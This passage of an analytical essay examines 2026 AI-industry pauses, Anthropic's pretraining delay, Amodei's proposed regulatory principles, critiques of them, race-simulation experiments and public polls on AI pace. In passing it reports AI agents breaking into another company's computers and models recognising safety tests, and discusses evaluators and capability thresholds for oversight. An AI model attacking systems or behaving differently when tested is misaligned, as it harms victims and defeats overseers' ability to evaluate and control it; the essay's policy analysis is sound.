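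Anthropic's longer delay was to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

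Amodei said no particular security incident prompted the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). That makes the delay the clearest case of a company slowing down by choice, although it came after months of incidents across the industry.

Amodei also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capability research. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model before it helps build the next one.

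He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true even if Lifland is right that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Six weeks may decide which company releases its next model first, but Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them when the run starts.

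### What rivals did and what the pauses cost

Google kept releasing models. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. The political website Freedom Bunker, in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a widely used index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development Amodei most wants to slow.

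OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. When Anthropic announced its delay in November, OpenAI proposed shared standards the same day but did not announce a delay of its own.

There is little evidence that the pauses lowered any model's rank. When Astra came out on 3 September, it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 (Willison, 2026). Four days later, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first with 53 points each (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). That revision changed Astra's rank more than anyone could attribute to a few weeks of restricted training.

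OpenAI's September pause was unlikely to reduce the company's revenue, because it did not affect ChatGPT or the models that other businesses pay to use. Anthropic also kept selling its models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and it led the Artificial Analysis index that month. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", but they did not give a figure.

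A longer delay came earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches.

### How good a test this was

The pauses contradict the strongest version of the claim that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI stopped training its best models twice in three months and remained one of the leaders. A company can evidently pause for a week or two, and perhaps six weeks, without losing that position.

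This does not show that a company could delay for six months without falling behind. Lost ground may not show until the next generation of models, and Anthropic has not yet begun pretraining the model it delayed. The two companies also slowed down at about the same time, so neither faced a rival at full speed in quite the way described in the game-theory models.

Most of the pauses followed an incident or a finding that made continuing dangerous for the company as well as for everyone else. If OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in August while OpenAI carried on as before, it could have faced lawsuits, new regulation and angry customers, so its incentive to stop was unusually strong. Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closest to a pause without that pressure, but outsiders cannot check it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or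 will see the run start.

The companies also chose when to stop, what to exempt and when they had done enough. These choices may have been sensible, but pauses on a company's own terms are weak evidence of whether it would obey a rule that made it lose the lead.

### Attempts to bind everyone

On 11 September Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states while keeping export controls. He writes that the steps don't have to happen strictly in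 that order.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could provide quick, reliable news that a rival has slowed down, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms lack. An evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm whether pretraining really started in January.

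Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators can't judge whether a training method is safe if they can't see it, so withholding trade secrets could leave some of the most important work unchecked.

The second step could violate antitrust law. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a concern for safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work. A court could reject a similar argument from AI companies that agreed to train more slowly. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company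 can still pause alone, and companies would not need an agreement if a law required them all to slow down.

September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoids the problem by leaving the pace of development alone. Besides controls and audits, it provides for a board committee at each company. The signatories can ignore it without legal penalty, as the Associated Press explained in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Amodei welcomes it for advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators, but two months later he was asking for legislation. He proposes five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

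1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before its release, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models and audit the companies. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
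4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. The government can block the training or use of models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without humans involved. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Federal law would set a minimum, and in most areas states could demand more. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

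Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the idea of a waiting period but would make it longer. He prefers to slow research by capping the compute companies use for it, whereas the fifth principle requires someone to judge whether safety has improved enough. OpenAI's August figures give his view some support. When the company restricted one model, researchers moved most of the chips to other models, which they could not do under a cap on all research.

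Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to Amodei's fifth principle. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main issue would be whether people could still monitor the model.

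One proposal is to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but outsiders can't check them because the company calculates them with internal code. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The measure would therefore need a lot of work before a regulator could use it to enforce the thresholds.

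### Regulatory capture, commercial motives and lost benefits

In October 2025, before any of these pauses, David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the charge was convenient for the White House and that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said.

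Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a more specific objection to the November essay. He argued that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that rules only companies with large legal teams can satisfy would let the leading firms keep out new competitors. Officials could abuse this power, and Amodei's defined procedure for blocking a model may not prevent that. But a company looking for protection would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit its liability, and Amodei argues against both. The rules also wouldn't apply to small companies until they approached the frontier.

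The timing of Anthropic's appeals has also attracted suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company called for a slowdown in June 2026, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors.

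The prospectus is evidence that the delay is real, since a company can be sued for lying in one, and it suggests that Anthropic did not invent the delay for publicity in November. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Investors evidently did not see the six-week delay as a serious loss, which could mean that restraint costs companies little or that this delay was too small to matter.

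People who accept Bostrom's reasoning would count the lives lost to delay. If Lifland is right that the pretraining delay postpones powerful AI by two or three days, and if that AI would prevent every death, the delay would lead to 340,000 to 510,000 deaths. It would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.006 percentage points. Lifland expects a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days to cause a delay of up to five months, which would have to cut that chance by more than about 0.3 points. These calculations overstate the deaths caused by delay, because even a very capable AI would take years to cure most diseases.

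### The charge that it is far too little

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström believed the only safe course was to stop, but after the September essay he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the figure to 85.

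He assumes there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days, even if nothing else progressed during them. On the same assumptions, the mandatory wait would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland's estimate is much lower. Companies could keep doing research with their older models during each wait, so much of the progress would continue.

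Mowshowitz doubts that the other principles would have much force. A company that wanted to evade a risk assessment requirement could write one report for the regulator and rely on another internally. He notes that Anthropic already has a document for California's AI law that is separate from its own policy. He supports independent audits of the reports but wants to know who would decide whether a report was good enough.

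Häggström's main complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do too. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. He sides with those who want OpenAI and Anthropic to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended SURA against the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA*.

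The pauses so far do little to settle that argument. Karnofsky expected a lone pause to strengthen Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic's investors did not punish it for a six-week delay, but it was still selling the highest-ranked model at the time. If Anthropic stopped on its own, Google and OpenAI would overtake it within months, and its influence would then depend on whether governments and the public took the stop as a warning.

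## What role-players, experts and the public choose

Real companies have slowed down too rarely to show how people usually behave in an AI race, so researchers have staged races with role-players or paid participants. Other researchers have asked people how fast AI should advance.

### Races around a table

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the years before transformative AI. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between capabilities and safety. The actions can be almost anything, from a treaty to a naval blockade, and teams can keep them secret. A facilitator decides what happens,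 rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. If a team deploys transformative AI, a final roll determines whether the system is safe.

Three facilitators, who also helped design the game, looked back on the 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They stressed the importance of safety to governments but often neglected it themselves until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

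Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification.

The games also count against the idea that a lead protects the country that holds it. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying transformative AI, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons. Players feared that the winner would permanently impose its values on them. The facilitators came to think that rivals need to guarantee each other's autonomy before anyone wins. They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement, and consider that outcome far better than a global catastrophe.

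In the games, several teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. As an illustration, if three teams each had an 80 per cent chance of building a safe system, all three would succeed only about half the time. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. Some teams paused before the last stage of development, which often led to a better ending. But the facilitators wrote the rules that link safety research to safe outcomes, so this is weak evidence that a pause would help in reality.

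The findings are also imprecise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly use words rather than counts to describe how often things happened, and facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games.

### Why a game might exaggerate or understate racing

Most games had eight to 12 players. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruists, a movement whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Strikingly, such people never delayed at the last moment. But their task was to act as a government or company would, so their choices may reflect how they think companies behave rather than what they would do in charge of one.

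Other features of the game encourage racing. Teams have win conditions, and nobody has to live with the consequences after the last turn. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and set the game up so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which a peaceful game would do less well.

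On the other hand, the players had no investors to satisfy, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, so each team had fewer rivals than a real company does. At least one team also pushed for safety in almost every game. These features probably make the game less competitive than the real industry.

In 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests, a choice no team in the game had made. OpenAI still had another leading model to sell and could release the new one later. A team in the last turn of the game has neither option, so the game may be a poor guide to earlier delays.

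The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 of its own tabletop exercises to write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with one ending in which the race continues and another in which the leading company slows down. The exercises helped the group imagine what might happen, but a scenario can't show how often players chose each path.

### Racing for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han ran a simpler race with real money. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. If the two were level, each won 50.

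A company that won or tied risked losing all its earnings if it had made unsafe choices. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose unsafely, and proportionally lower for players who did so less often.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always choose safely each earn 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player takes a 10 per cent risk of losing everything but otherwise wins outright, and can expect about 99 units. If both always choose unsafely, each can expect only about 7. A little recklessness is therefore tempting, because it greatly raises a player's expected earnings as long as the other player doesn't respond, much as it does for the teams in Armstrong's model.

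Participants chose unsafely 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60.

The researchers found the other patterns only when they explored the data afterwards. The clearest was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. That effect depended on what both players had done in the previous round, and it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

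If players mostly copy each other, they may also copy restraint, which would help companies that can see what their rivals are doing. But a reckless player could not harm anyone else in the game, and players might behave differently if they expected a rival's unsafe choice to ruin them both.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

In October 2023, Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked them what rate of global progress over the next five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

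About 27 per cent of the researchers preferred the current speed of AI development, and the rest split fairly evenly between slower and faster, according to The Decoder. Much faster progress was the choice of 15.6 per cent, about three times as many as wanted much slower progress. More than half of the researchers thought that other people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

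Survey respondents had to assume that everyone's speed would change equally, so researchers who wanted faster progress weren't just afraid of losing a race to China or a corporate rival. This supports the argument from benefits, although AI researchers also gain personally from a growing field. The survey is now old, and its respondents had seen GPT-4 but not agents that break into other companies' computers or models that recognise safety tests. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing know more about those systems, but they chose to sign, so they don't represent their colleagues.

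### What Americans say about the pace

Americans are much less divided. In some polls, they judged the current speed of AI development (Labow, 2026; *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*; Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 2026). In others, they chose between going faster and being careful (Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*; Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

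| Source | Date of poll | Respondents | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vox | 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Fox News | 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly, at the right pace or too slowly | About 60% too quickly, 30% right, 6% too slowly |
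| Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace or too slowly | 64% too fast, about a quarter right, 8% too slowly |

The wording affects the size of the majority, because hardly anyone objects to care in the abstract and some questions make the alternative sound foolish. In a 2025 poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77 per cent preferred that companies get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 per cent chose speed despite possible mistakes. Questions about the present speed are fairer because people can say that it is about right, and about six in ten still say it is too fast. The January question was about the use of AI, however, so someone who dislikes chatbots in schools could have agreed without wanting companies to train models more slowly.

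The September poll ran while companies were disclosing incidents and calling for a slower pace, and OpenAI announced its wider training pause on the poll's second day. The news may have influenced the answers, but the January poll found a similar majority months before the attack in July. The differences between the polls are too small, and their questions too varied, to show whether opinion has changed since 2023.

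Concern about the pace is also bipartisan. In the September poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, even though a Republican president opposed slowing it.

### Better, possible, or alone?

People who say AI is moving too fast think slower would be better, but they may doubt that anyone can slow it, or may oppose slowing it in their own country while others continue.

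The polls offer only indirect evidence on whether people think a slowdown is possible. In January, 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed in May held the doubt described in its title. These people may think their government is incompetent or unwilling without thinking that development is unstoppable. But a rule on the pace of development would need a government that people trusted to enforce it. In September, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

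None of these polls included a question on whether the United States should slow down if China didn't, and the closest evidence is mixed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most wanted AI development to slow but not stop, and most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the other September poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

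Wanting slower AI development conflicts with wanting a lead over China only if China keeps going and the slowdown lasts longer than the American lead. A pollster would have to describe that situation to people to learn which wish they would give up. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah whom the Associated Press interviewed, rejected the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it", but one interview cannot show how common her view is.

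The public accepts much of the rest of the case against slowing. Most respondents in the September CBS survey expected AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that six in ten expected AI to improve American scientific research, and that nearly nine in ten thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. People who fear such attacks have a reason to want strong American AI, but only 37 per cent expected AI to help national security.

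The public differs from the defenders of speed mainly in how it weighs the benefits against the dangers. An October 2026 poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* found that 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, though people were evenly split on whether it was good for them personally. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, and about as many saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

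The pollsters did not mention the downsides of a delay when they asked about pace. Someone who calls the present pace too fast might answer differently if a five-month delay meant five more months without a treatment for a sick parent, or might accept a much longer delay if it greatly reduced the chance of catastrophe. Respondents also cannot know how much safer a delay would make AI, and specialists disagree about this too. The polls covered only Americans, so they do not settle the question of worldwide consent that Haggstrom raised.
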